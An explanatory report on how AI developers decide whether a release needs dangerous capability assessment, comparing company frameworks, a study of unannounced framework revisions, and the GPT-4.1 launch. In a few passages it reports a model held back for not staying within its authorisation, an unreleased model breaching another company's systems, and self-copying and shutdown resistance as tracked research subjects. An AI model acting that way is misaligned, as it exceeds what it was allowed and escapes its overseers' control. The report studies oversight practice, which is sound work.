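# When AI developers say a release needs no dangerous capability assessment

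## What does it mean to say a release is out of scope?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test their strongest models for the ability to help cause severe harm, usually before release. They publish accounts of this testing, and many have written policies on when they will do it, but these policies do not cover every release. A developer may release several models and versions within a few months, and it usually decides for itself whether the duties to test and report apply to each one. A scope rule is the part of a policy or law that determines which releases require testing or reporting, and a trigger is the condition that brings a release under that rule. An exemption is a developer's decision that a release falls outside the rule, whether or not the developer announces it.

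### How developers test and report

A dangerous capability assessment combines tests and expert judgment to find out whether a model could help cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Assessments usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions on troubleshooting the laboratory work. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it.

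The tests vary widely in cost and in the strength of the evidence they give. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common types. A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer infers that it is safe too. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can help with a specific step that experts think would otherwise stop an attacker, such as laboratory procedures that a novice couldn't carry out alone. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a long stretch of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

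Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the result of such a comparison as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people working with the model and H is the performance of people working without it. A value of 1 means the model gave no help, and a value of 5 means people performed five times as well with it. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. Automated tests cannot measure this ratio directly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that such tests are broad and repeatable but poor at modelling the back-and-forth of real misuse, while the results of human trials depend heavily on who takes part, for how long and on what tasks.

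A safety framework is a developer's policy on which capabilities it tests for, the level at which it acts (the capability threshold) and what it then does. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. They cover only written commitments, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless in practice. But Stelling and colleagues found that the wording left companies so much discretion that an outsider would often struggle to tell whether a company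 had kept its commitments.

If a developer publishes the results, they appear in a system card. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), the older term is "model card", from a 2018 proposal for documenting a single model. Meta later developed the system card, arguing that risk arises in the whole product and not in the model alone. In practice, developers now use both terms for similar documents. Google reports its safety testing in model cards, while OpenAI and Anthropic use system cards. The cards vary widely in length, with more than two hundred pages for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and six for Google's first card on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

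Developers start deciding whether a model needs assessment before there is anything to test. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some set a minimum amount of training computation below which they do not assess a model, unless it specialises in an area such as biological sequence data. For larger training runs, staff consider whether the model will be a flagship, whether its design is new and what kinds of input it will handle. During training they may watch benchmark scores for sudden jumps.

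OpenAI assesses a candidate for release in roughly these steps. Every model that the framework covers goes through automated screening tests, with warning levels that OpenAI sets in advance. Staff compile the results into a report for an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for slower work such as expert red-teaming (specialists try to draw dangerous help out of the model) or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. In a separate report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum says that most frameworks share this outline, with internal teams assessing capabilities and then safeguards.

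A developer may release a model in stages or hold it back entirely. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities before the public launch on 9 July 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is a problem with how the model behaves, which is separate from whether it has dangerous knowledge.

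### What an exemption can remove

An exemption can take effect at several points on this route, and readers cannot tell which from the word alone. At the earliest point, it removes the dangerous capability tests altogether. The Frontier Model Forum writes that models that developers expect to stay well below the frontier "typically bypass" assessment, and it regards the early screening as sufficient evidence of low risk. In such a case nobody, including the developer, has measured what the finished model can do in the dangerous domains.

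In other cases, the developer runs some tests but not a full assessment. It may run only the screening tests, or test only where the release differs from a reference model, meaning the earlier or larger model whose assessment is supposed to cover it. For example, GPT-5.5-Pro has the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses far more computation on its answers. OpenAI tested it separately only where it thought the difference mattered. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, considers this practice fine in most cases. Partial testing gives the developer some evidence but leaves more room for error than a full assessment would.

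A developer may also run its tests but publish the results late, or never. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the six-page model card three weeks later, while maintaining that the model had undergone rigorous checks. If that is right, the company knew what it was releasing but the public did not. The delay matters because outsiders cannot catch mistakes in results they have not seen. But releasing a model that nobody has examined is a different failing, and a company can easily rebut criticism that treats the two as the same.

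The three are hard to tell apart from outside, because a missing system card is consistent with all of them. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", a reason that describes the model's rank but doesn't show which tests OpenAI had run. A general assurance of safety is only slightly more informative. Google's launch post for Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned a review by the company's Responsibility and Safety Committee, but *EvalCards* (2025) noted that the post gave no concrete findings, didn't describe the red-teaming and didn't list the benchmarks behind the review.

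Even a thorough card may leave the question open, because models change after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact fixed version it had tested. Even then, some of Anthropic's dangerous capability figures were the highest scores across several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety document. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A developer that changes a model without announcing it is in effect making an exemption that outsiders cannot see or dispute.

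One person did the scoring for Abraham and Bucknall's study, which relied on public documents and ordinary access, so it measures disclosure and cannot show how many updates went untested. Independent testing could in principle fill this gap. But six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict or could plausibly restrict benchmarking, and the evaluators companies invite often get limited access, information and time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

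### Five grounds for an exemption

Developers can defend an exemption on five main grounds. Each makes a factual claim, and the claim can be false.

| Ground | What it asserts | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Not a frontier model | Stronger models exist, so this one is not among those that need a full assessment. | It is weaker in the dangerous domains themselves, not just on average, and has no special skill, tool or type of input that changes the risk. |
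| Experimental release | This is a preview or trial, so the duties begin with the final version. | Few people can use it, the developer can withdraw it quickly, and the harm in question could not happen in the meantime. |
| Small update | Too little has changed since the last assessment to matter. | All the changes since that assessment, added together, leave dangerous capabilities about where they were. |
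| Distilled or derived model | It comes from an assessed model and can do no more than that model. | The assessment of the reference model was sound, and the derivation neither added dangerous capability nor removed safeguards on which the verdict relied. |
| No marginal capability | It lets people do nothing dangerous that existing models and tools do not already allow. | The alternatives offer the same help to the same people, at similar cost and with no stronger safeguards. |

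A frontier model (first row) is one of the most capable models of its time, though some laws define the term by training computation instead. Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a larger one.

General ability is an imperfect guide to the claims in the right-hand column. The Frontier Model Forum generally favours lighter treatment for weaker models, but accepts that a new type of input useful for laboratory work could warrant thorough assessment even in a model that scores below the frontier on general benchmarks. Derived models raise a further difficulty, because a smaller copy might know less than the original but also refuse fewer harmful requests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns models that anyone can download and modify, warns that safety properties do not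 automatically carry over to derivatives.

### The case for having exemptions at all

There are good reasons why nobody proposes a laboratory study for every release. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a relative capability assessment takes days, and that a bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying. Threat simulations are so demanding that the Forum doubts they are feasible, or even informative, for every model, and it suggests running them periodically to gauge the overall state of risk. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that large human studies take months. A study that meets their standard compares people alone, the model alone and people with the model, and has enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern.

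Developers do not wait that long between releases. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it gave the faster pace as a reason for relying on automated tests, and the pace has not slowed. After the July launch of GPT-5.6 and the September decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-6.2 by 21 November 2026 (reviewed in Mowshowitz, 2026). Vaccaro and colleagues argue that requiring a full human study of every version could bring evaluation to a halt and leave policymakers responding to outdated threats. Many releases also cannot plausibly add risk. If a cheaper model does worse than its predecessor on every relevant test, a virologist's time is better spent examining the next flagship model.

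Vaccaro and colleagues propose to save effort by forecasting how much a model would help people in practice. Their forecast has the form U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ, where U is that help, each BM is a score on a public benchmark, and each β is a weight estimated from past human studies. A minor version would need only the benchmark scores, with human trials kept for spot checks and for forecasts above a preset limit. The proposal is weakest in assuming that the past relation between scores and real help still holds for a new model. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict how much a benchmark gain will change real-world capability.

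The effort an assessment takes is a good reason to skip the months-long study for a minor release, but developers sometimes need it to justify more than that. It is a much weaker reason to skip automated tests that take days, and almost no reason to withhold results the developer already has, since most of the work is done by then. Editing a report for publication takes some work, and the developer can leave out the details that would help an attacker.

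### What companies promised in Seoul

The best-known public promise on these matters is the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government published on 21 May 2024, the first day of the summit it hosted with South Korea. The government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), listed 16 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. More joined later. AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text under the same title.

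The commitments are voluntary. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life cycle, including before deployment, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies also promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They would be open about how they carried out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

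Because the deadline applies only to the frameworks and not to the reports on individual models, a company that publishes its results two months after launch can claim to have kept its promise to report. A critic can answer that the promise means little if the public is already using the model when the report comes out.

A rule at the very end of the document limits all references to AI models to frontier models, which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, that covers a model that equals the best in existence on the day of its release, but not a slightly weaker one that would have led the field a year earlier. The definition also does not specify whether "most advanced" refers to the whole industry or to the company's own models. The commitments do not appoint anyone to decide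 such questions, so each signatory decides them for its own releases.

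## What rules do companies set for deciding, and who applies them?

In practice, the companies' own safety frameworks contain the rules for deciding whether a release needs an assessment. These rules differ considerably in what they measure, and most have changed since the companies first published them.

### OpenAI's "plausible chance" test

OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework (version 2, dated 15 April 2025) covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks that go with that threshold (section 3.2). A Safeguards Report is an internal document that lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against them, and the evidence that those protections work.

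Because the rule applies to deployments, an old model can come back into scope if OpenAI offers it in a new way. But the rule is narrower than it could be because OpenAI sets thresholds for only three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2, OpenAI stopped handling persuasion under the framework. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to a list of subjects for further research, which have no thresholds. So a model's ability to copy itself, however great, is not enough to bring a release under the scope rule.

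OpenAI doesn't give a number for "plausible" or describe how staff should estimate the chance, so two employees could apply different standards and both claim to have followed the rule. A cautious employee might consider a 2% chance of reaching the "High" biology threshold plausible, given that severe harm means thousands of deaths, while a colleague who is keen to release the model might require closer to even odds.

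This vagueness matters more because OpenAI promises to run its screening tests on every covered model, so someone has to decide whether a model is covered before the framework guarantees any test of it. Those tests would be the most direct evidence on whether the model could plausibly reach a threshold. OpenAI may well run them on other models too, and staff probably look at early benchmark scores, but the framework doesn't require any testing of a model that staff place outside the scope rule.

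OpenAI's general test excludes risks that a Safeguards Report already addresses. Suppose OpenAI has released a model that reached the High threshold in biology, and has a report on the filters and monitoring around it. A new model with the same biological ability could fall outside the test even if it were certain to reach the threshold, because the report already addresses the risk. This exception makes sense if the same filters protect both models, but less so for protections that OpenAI trains into each model separately, such as refusals, which could be weaker in the new one.

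OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3;
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use;
- any significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply;
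- incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The example of frontier models largely closes the gap around Safeguards Reports, because it covers every such model even if an old report would be enough. But the framework doesn't define a frontier model. It names o1 and o3, which helps only a little because readers still can't tell how far behind them a model must fall before it stops counting. Frontier models are also only an example. The framework covers any other release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, so under OpenAI's own rule, it isn't enough to say that a model is not a frontier model.

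The wording on updates and distilled models has a different problem, which is the word "unexpectedly". A large increase that OpenAI planned for would not be unexpected, although it matters just as much for safety. The general test may still cover such a release. Also, staff can discover an unexpected increase only by measuring the update, and an exemption may remove that step.

OpenAI can also apply the framework before a model is released. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it will choose a suitable checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) and treat it as covered by the framework.

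### The footnote on derived models

A footnote to the same part of the framework covers models that OpenAI makes from other models by distillation, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of material) or quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run). If OpenAI has already found that the original model does not cross a High threshold, the derived model will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly.

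The footnote applies only if the original model stayed below High, so it doesn't cover a small model distilled from one that reached High or the more severe "Critical" level. The phrase "safety measures" is also ambiguous. It could mean extra protections, which would be a modest claim, since a model without dangerous abilities needs few of them. Or it could include the tests, which would make the footnote an exemption from assessment. The footnote's position beneath the list of covered deployments favours the broader reading, but the text doesn't settle it. Establishing whether derived models also stay below High requires evidence from those models.

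In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what had changed, and classed this change as a weakening that OpenAI did not announce. OpenAI's account of version 2 has twelve items, on subjects such as the new list of tracked dangers and the role of its advisory group, and none mentions the footnote.

### Who applies the rule at OpenAI

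If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. The group consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs to make.

The group settles ambiguous cases, but the framework doesn't specify who decides that a case is ambiguous. A product team that thinks a release is obviously out of scope may never ask the group. The leadership can also reject the group's advice or act without it, and in OpenAI's words the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

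OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of test results and of the group's recommendations, and can report suspected violations through a formal channel. These internal checks could expose a bad exemption that reached the group, because employees would have a record to question. They would help much less with an exemption that a team made informally. Either way, the framework does not require OpenAI to tell the public that it considered a release and found it out of scope.

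The people who carry out the work may also have changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If the report is accurate, the reorganization would change who prepares the evidence but not who has the formal final say on scope, because the Safety Advisory Group is a separate body.

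### Publication has its own condition

Section 5.2 sets a different criterion for when OpenAI publishes. For "major deployments", OpenAI promises to release information about its results, including the scope of the testing, the evaluations in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying. If a model is beyond a High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect intellectual property or safety.

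"Major" has no definition either, and the promise has no deadline. The public is entitled to see results only if OpenAI considers a release both covered and major. OpenAI could assess a covered model in full, decide that the launch was minor, and publish nothing without breaking the promise. If a launch is major but the model is not covered, there may be no results to publish.

This makes the system card very important. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, says that what version 2 requires on the level of assurance from safeguards "isn't much of a commitment". It also says that the framework has little detail on the evaluations themselves, so readers have to judge them from OpenAI's system cards.

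### What OpenAI promised before, and what may come next

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the framework, had a more concrete rule on when to test. The company committed to running evaluations often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, a training run of the same size has twice the effective compute.

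OpenAI had a reasonable case for dropping the doubling rule. It explained in version 2 that advances in reasoning could now unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", and a trigger that counts training computation will tend to miss such gains. But the Beta used the number only as a minimum, alongside the broader duty to catch any non-trivial change, and OpenAI could have kept it as one. The number at least required staff to make a calculation that someone else in the company could repeat, which "plausible chance" doesn't require.

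The same revision also weakened OpenAI's commitment to outside access. In the Beta, OpenAI committed to keep giving external researchers and governments access to its models for deeper testing. Under version 2, it will work with third parties if it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. Zhu found no mention of this change in OpenAI's account either.

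Version 2 still appears to be the latest version. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, but gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewrite was under way. The immediate causes were a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model, and early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

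In version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that Astra had reached that level for cyberattacks, and still linked to the April 2025 framework as the one OpenAI was applying. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, and it did require stronger safeguards for Astra. But someone who read only the framework in September would not have known which rules governed OpenAI's most dangerous model.

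Some of the new practice goes further than section 3.2 because it starts before release. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher". Sol is an existing OpenAI model, which gives this rule a specific point of comparison that the framework's scope rule lacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. It adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

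That "may" is not necessarily a step back from version 2, though it looks like one. Under version 2, a report on every covered model goes to the group. The November post also covers decisions throughout training, many of which would never have gone to the group before, and a post does not amend the framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether the group's role in deciding scope has changed until OpenAI publishes a new version.

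### Anthropic's move from a trigger to a calendar

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to have a far more specific trigger. Under version 2.2, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model qualified if it improved notably on automated tests in risky domains, which Anthropic defined as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute. It also qualified if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also call for an assessment at their discretion.

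Whether a new model needed an assessment depended largely on which earlier model it was compared with. If each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before it, no model reaches the fourfold trigger when compared with its immediate predecessor. But if models are compared with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, the third release after that model has about 3.4 times its effective compute (1.5³) and the fourth has about 5.1 times (1.5⁴), so the fourth needs an assessment.

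The six-month test covered improvements made after a model's main training, when better fine-tuning or better tools can make it much more useful with very little computation. Anthropic measured these in calendar time because, as it acknowledged in the policy, it did not yet have a metric for their effect. Calendar time is a crude measure, but everyone can agree on how many months have passed.

The trigger had weaknesses. Anthropic calculated effective compute from information it did not share, so outsiders could not check the figure. The rule required no comprehensive assessment for a model with 3.9 times the effective compute, released five months after the last assessment, unless the officer asked for one. Nobody knows whether dangerous abilities could appear before a fourfold increase. Still, Anthropic had stated in advance how big a change would require an assessment, and an employee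 could have pointed to the number.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, no longer has this trigger. Its closest counterpart is a schedule for Risk Reports, which describe the dangers from Anthropic's models and how the company is handling them. Anthropic produces one every three to six months. Zhu notes that Anthropic gave the new schedule in its announcement but did not say there that it had removed the fourfold test.

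With a fixed reporting schedule, nobody needs to argue that a particular update was too small to matter, because a report is due in any case. But the schedule isn't tied to release dates. On its own, it would allow a model released the day after one report to go up to six months before the next, long after the public had started using it. In practice the gap has been smaller, because Anthropic has continued to publish system cards for individual models, such as the very long one for Claude Opus 4.7.

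The policy still uses some comparisons between models. Anthropic compares a model that it uses only internally with other models to determine whether a Risk Report has to cover it, and version 3.1 changed which models Anthropic uses for that comparison. Anthropic published a redline (a copy with every edit marked) that shows the change. But Zhu found no mention of the change in either of the written summaries, and no statement anywhere of whether it meant that Risk Reports had to cover more internal models or fewer.

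The consequences of a bad result also changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would pause training of a model that needed stronger security until that security was in place. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it will delay development as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Zhu counts this among the changes that Anthropic did announce, and Anthropic explained its reasons at length. The change might reduce the pressure to declare models exempt, because whether Anthropic must stop after an alarming result now depends on its lead over competitors.

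### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, assesses the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It assesses a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The word "external" leaves out models that only Google's staff use. For later versions, it is difficult to decide which increases are material. A developer that looks only at a 3% average gain on a general benchmark could miss a large gain in one area of biology.

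The thresholds behind this rule have become less exact. In version 2.0, one threshold for automated AI research concerned a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress substantially faster (twice as fast, for example) than in 2020–2024. In version 3.0, it concerns a model that "has been used" to make progress substantially faster than "historical rates". Zhu emphasises the removal of the figure; in its announcement, Google DeepMind wrote only that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The removal of "can" may matter more, because an assessment before release is supposed to find out what a model could do, and it is hard to apply a threshold at that stage if it depends on what people have already done with the model.

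Google DeepMind also became less specific about who decides. It used to name three internal councils, but version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function" instead. The change may just reflect a reorganisation, but outsiders no longer know whom to ask about an exemption.

At Meta and xAI, the changes that Zhu quotes concern what happens after a test. Under its earlier rule, Meta would not externally release a "frontier AI" that reached its "high" risk level by providing significant help towards a catastrophic outcome. Under version 2 (2026), Meta can deploy such a model if it has strong evidence that its mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta stated this plainly in its list of changes. The rule still depends on the term "frontier AI", so it does not cover a model that Meta places below the frontier.

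xAI had an unusually concrete standard until recently. It would deploy a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and it planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks. In June 2026 it replaced this with general criteria for deciding whether each "systemic risk" that it has identified is acceptable, with a margin of safety. The old bar was low, and a model that lies 49% of the time is nobody's idea of a safe one. But a reader could check whether a model had cleared it. xAI published no account of this revision or of any of its earlier ones.

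Smaller companies have moved the same way. Naver, a South Korean technology company, used to aim to run an evaluation every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It replaced this with separate criteria for context, use and impact, and announced the change in a press release.

The table sets out the current rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google (which owns Google DeepMind) also signed the Seoul promise to report publicly on their frontier models.

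| Company | Trigger | Comparator | Who decides | Promise to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (version 2, 2025) | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses | Fixed thresholds and earlier reports | Staff at first; the Safety Advisory Group in ambiguous cases; the leadership can act without it | Results for "major deployments", with no deadline |
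| Anthropic (version 3.0 onwards, 2026) | The calendar: a Risk Report every three to six months | Other models, for deciding which internal models a report covers | Anthropic | The Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind | First external deployment of a new frontier model; later versions with new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Earlier versions of the model | An "appropriate governance function" | The Seoul promise, with no deadline |
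| Meta (version 2, 2026) | External deployment of a "frontier AI" | Fixed risk levels | Meta | The Seoul promise, with no deadline |
| xAI (June 2026) | A systemic risk that xAI has identified | General criteria for acceptable risk | xAI | The Seoul promise, with no deadline |

In every row, the company applies its own rule to its own release. The only numerical trigger an outsider could look up is the number of months between Anthropic's reports. These policies are voluntary, and the law may impose firmer tests. For example, OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal thresholds for training computation.

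### How visible the changes are

Anyone disputing an exemption needs to know which rule was in force on the day of the release. Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, observed that without a list of changes, an outsider cannot tell whether a company has adapted its framework or weakened it. Their scores describe each framework at one moment. In September 2026, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure the revisions.

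Twelve developers had published frameworks, and Zhu collected every public version he could find. Seven had at least two versions to compare. For twelve pairs of consecutive versions, he matched each commitment in the earlier version to its counterpart in the later one and looked for new commitments. This gave 710 commitments in all. He counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who was responsible, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result. He did not count rewording or renumbering.

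He then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change was "announced" if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the account pointed to the commitment, or to the kind of commitment, but not to the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it was "silent". If M is the number of material changes, P the number that the developer partially announced and S the number that it left silent, the two rates are:

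strict rate = (S + P) / M = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = S / M = 118 / 392 = 30%

The 392 changes come from six developers. xAI is not counted because it published no accounts to compare. In about a third of cases, the developer hinted that something in an area had changed, and in nearly another third it gave no hint. Anthropic's fourfold test counts as partially announced because the company's announcement described the new schedule of reports but didn't mention the old trigger.

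On the strict count, 60% of changes to triggers and thresholds were silent, much like the rest, but on the lenient count only 18% were. Developers usually indicated that something about their thresholds had changed but didn't say what. For changes to which capabilities a company would evaluate, the rates were 46% on the strict count and 25% on the lenient one. That category has only 28 changes with an account, and Zhu draws no conclusions from differences between categories. He does observe that developers repeatedly removed numbers from their triggers and thresholds.

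OpenAI's revision from the Beta to version 2 was close to the average for silence, at 57% on the strict count and 24% on the lenient one. Its changes were more one-sided than average. Zhu classed 30 of the 32 existing commitments that changed materially as weaker, removed or moved elsewhere.

Across all the developers, 230 of 306 such changes (75%) weakened the commitment. This figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added, and counting them lowers the weakened share to about 48%. A new clause may commit a company to very little, but a framework that loses one promise and gains two is not obviously weaker. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening whenever it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. That choice made little difference, since excluding those mixed cases only lowers the 75% to 70%.

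The study found that companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict count, they did not fully announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, which covers only changes they left out altogether, the figures were 33% and 30%. The gap on the strict count therefore arose mostly because developers were more likely to describe weakenings in vague terms.

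Zhu does not infer intent from this. Changelog writers may simply be proudest of what they have added, and by "silence" he means only that something is missing from the public record. His caution seems right, because a vague line about "less prescriptive" requirements could come from a company that wants to hide that it has weakened its rules, or from an editor summarising forty changes on one page.

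The main reason for caution is the study's method. Language models made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied, helped with the first round of coding and did all the reliability checks, and no human except Zhu coded the changes independently. There is no sign that the models favoured Anthropic, whose move to version 3.0 scored 67% on the strict count, slightly worse than average. The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction. On whether the developer had announced it, two further models matched Zhu's final codes only weakly, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all these disagreements were over whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced".

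After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because he reclassified silent changes as partially announced. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that developers don't fully describe most material changes, but much less certain how many they don't mention at all.

Itemised lists also did only slightly better than prose announcements, and with just eight revisions to compare, the difference could easily be chance. A redline solves the problem almost automatically because it marks every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision, which removed the fourfold trigger. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

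A reader who follows every announced version of a framework can still miss changes. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a framework file with a different text under the same address or version label, and two of those replacements materially changed a commitment. Two people could therefore correctly read documents with the same name and disagree about what the company had promised.

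## Why did OpenAI publish no system card for GPT-4.1?

OpenAI said it published no system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The company released the model in April 2025, claiming large gains in coding, and added it to ChatGPT a month later. OpenAI then published some safety results, but none on dangerous capabilities.

### The launch in April 2025

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. At first it offered them only through its API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own products. In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, the company claimed that the three models outperformed GPT-4o, an earlier general-purpose model, and its smaller version "across the board".

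OpenAI gave the most prominence to the gain in programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixing described problems in real code repositories, GPT-4.1 completed 54.6% of the tasks, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because they would not run on its systems. Counting those as failures lowers GPT-4.1's score to 52.1%. The new models could also process up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once, up from 128,000 for GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that better instruction-following and handling of long texts made the models "considerably more effective at powering agents".

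The launch post has pages of benchmark results and customer reports, but nothing on safety testing. The day after the launch, TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted a spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, as saying that there "won't be a separate system card" because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model".

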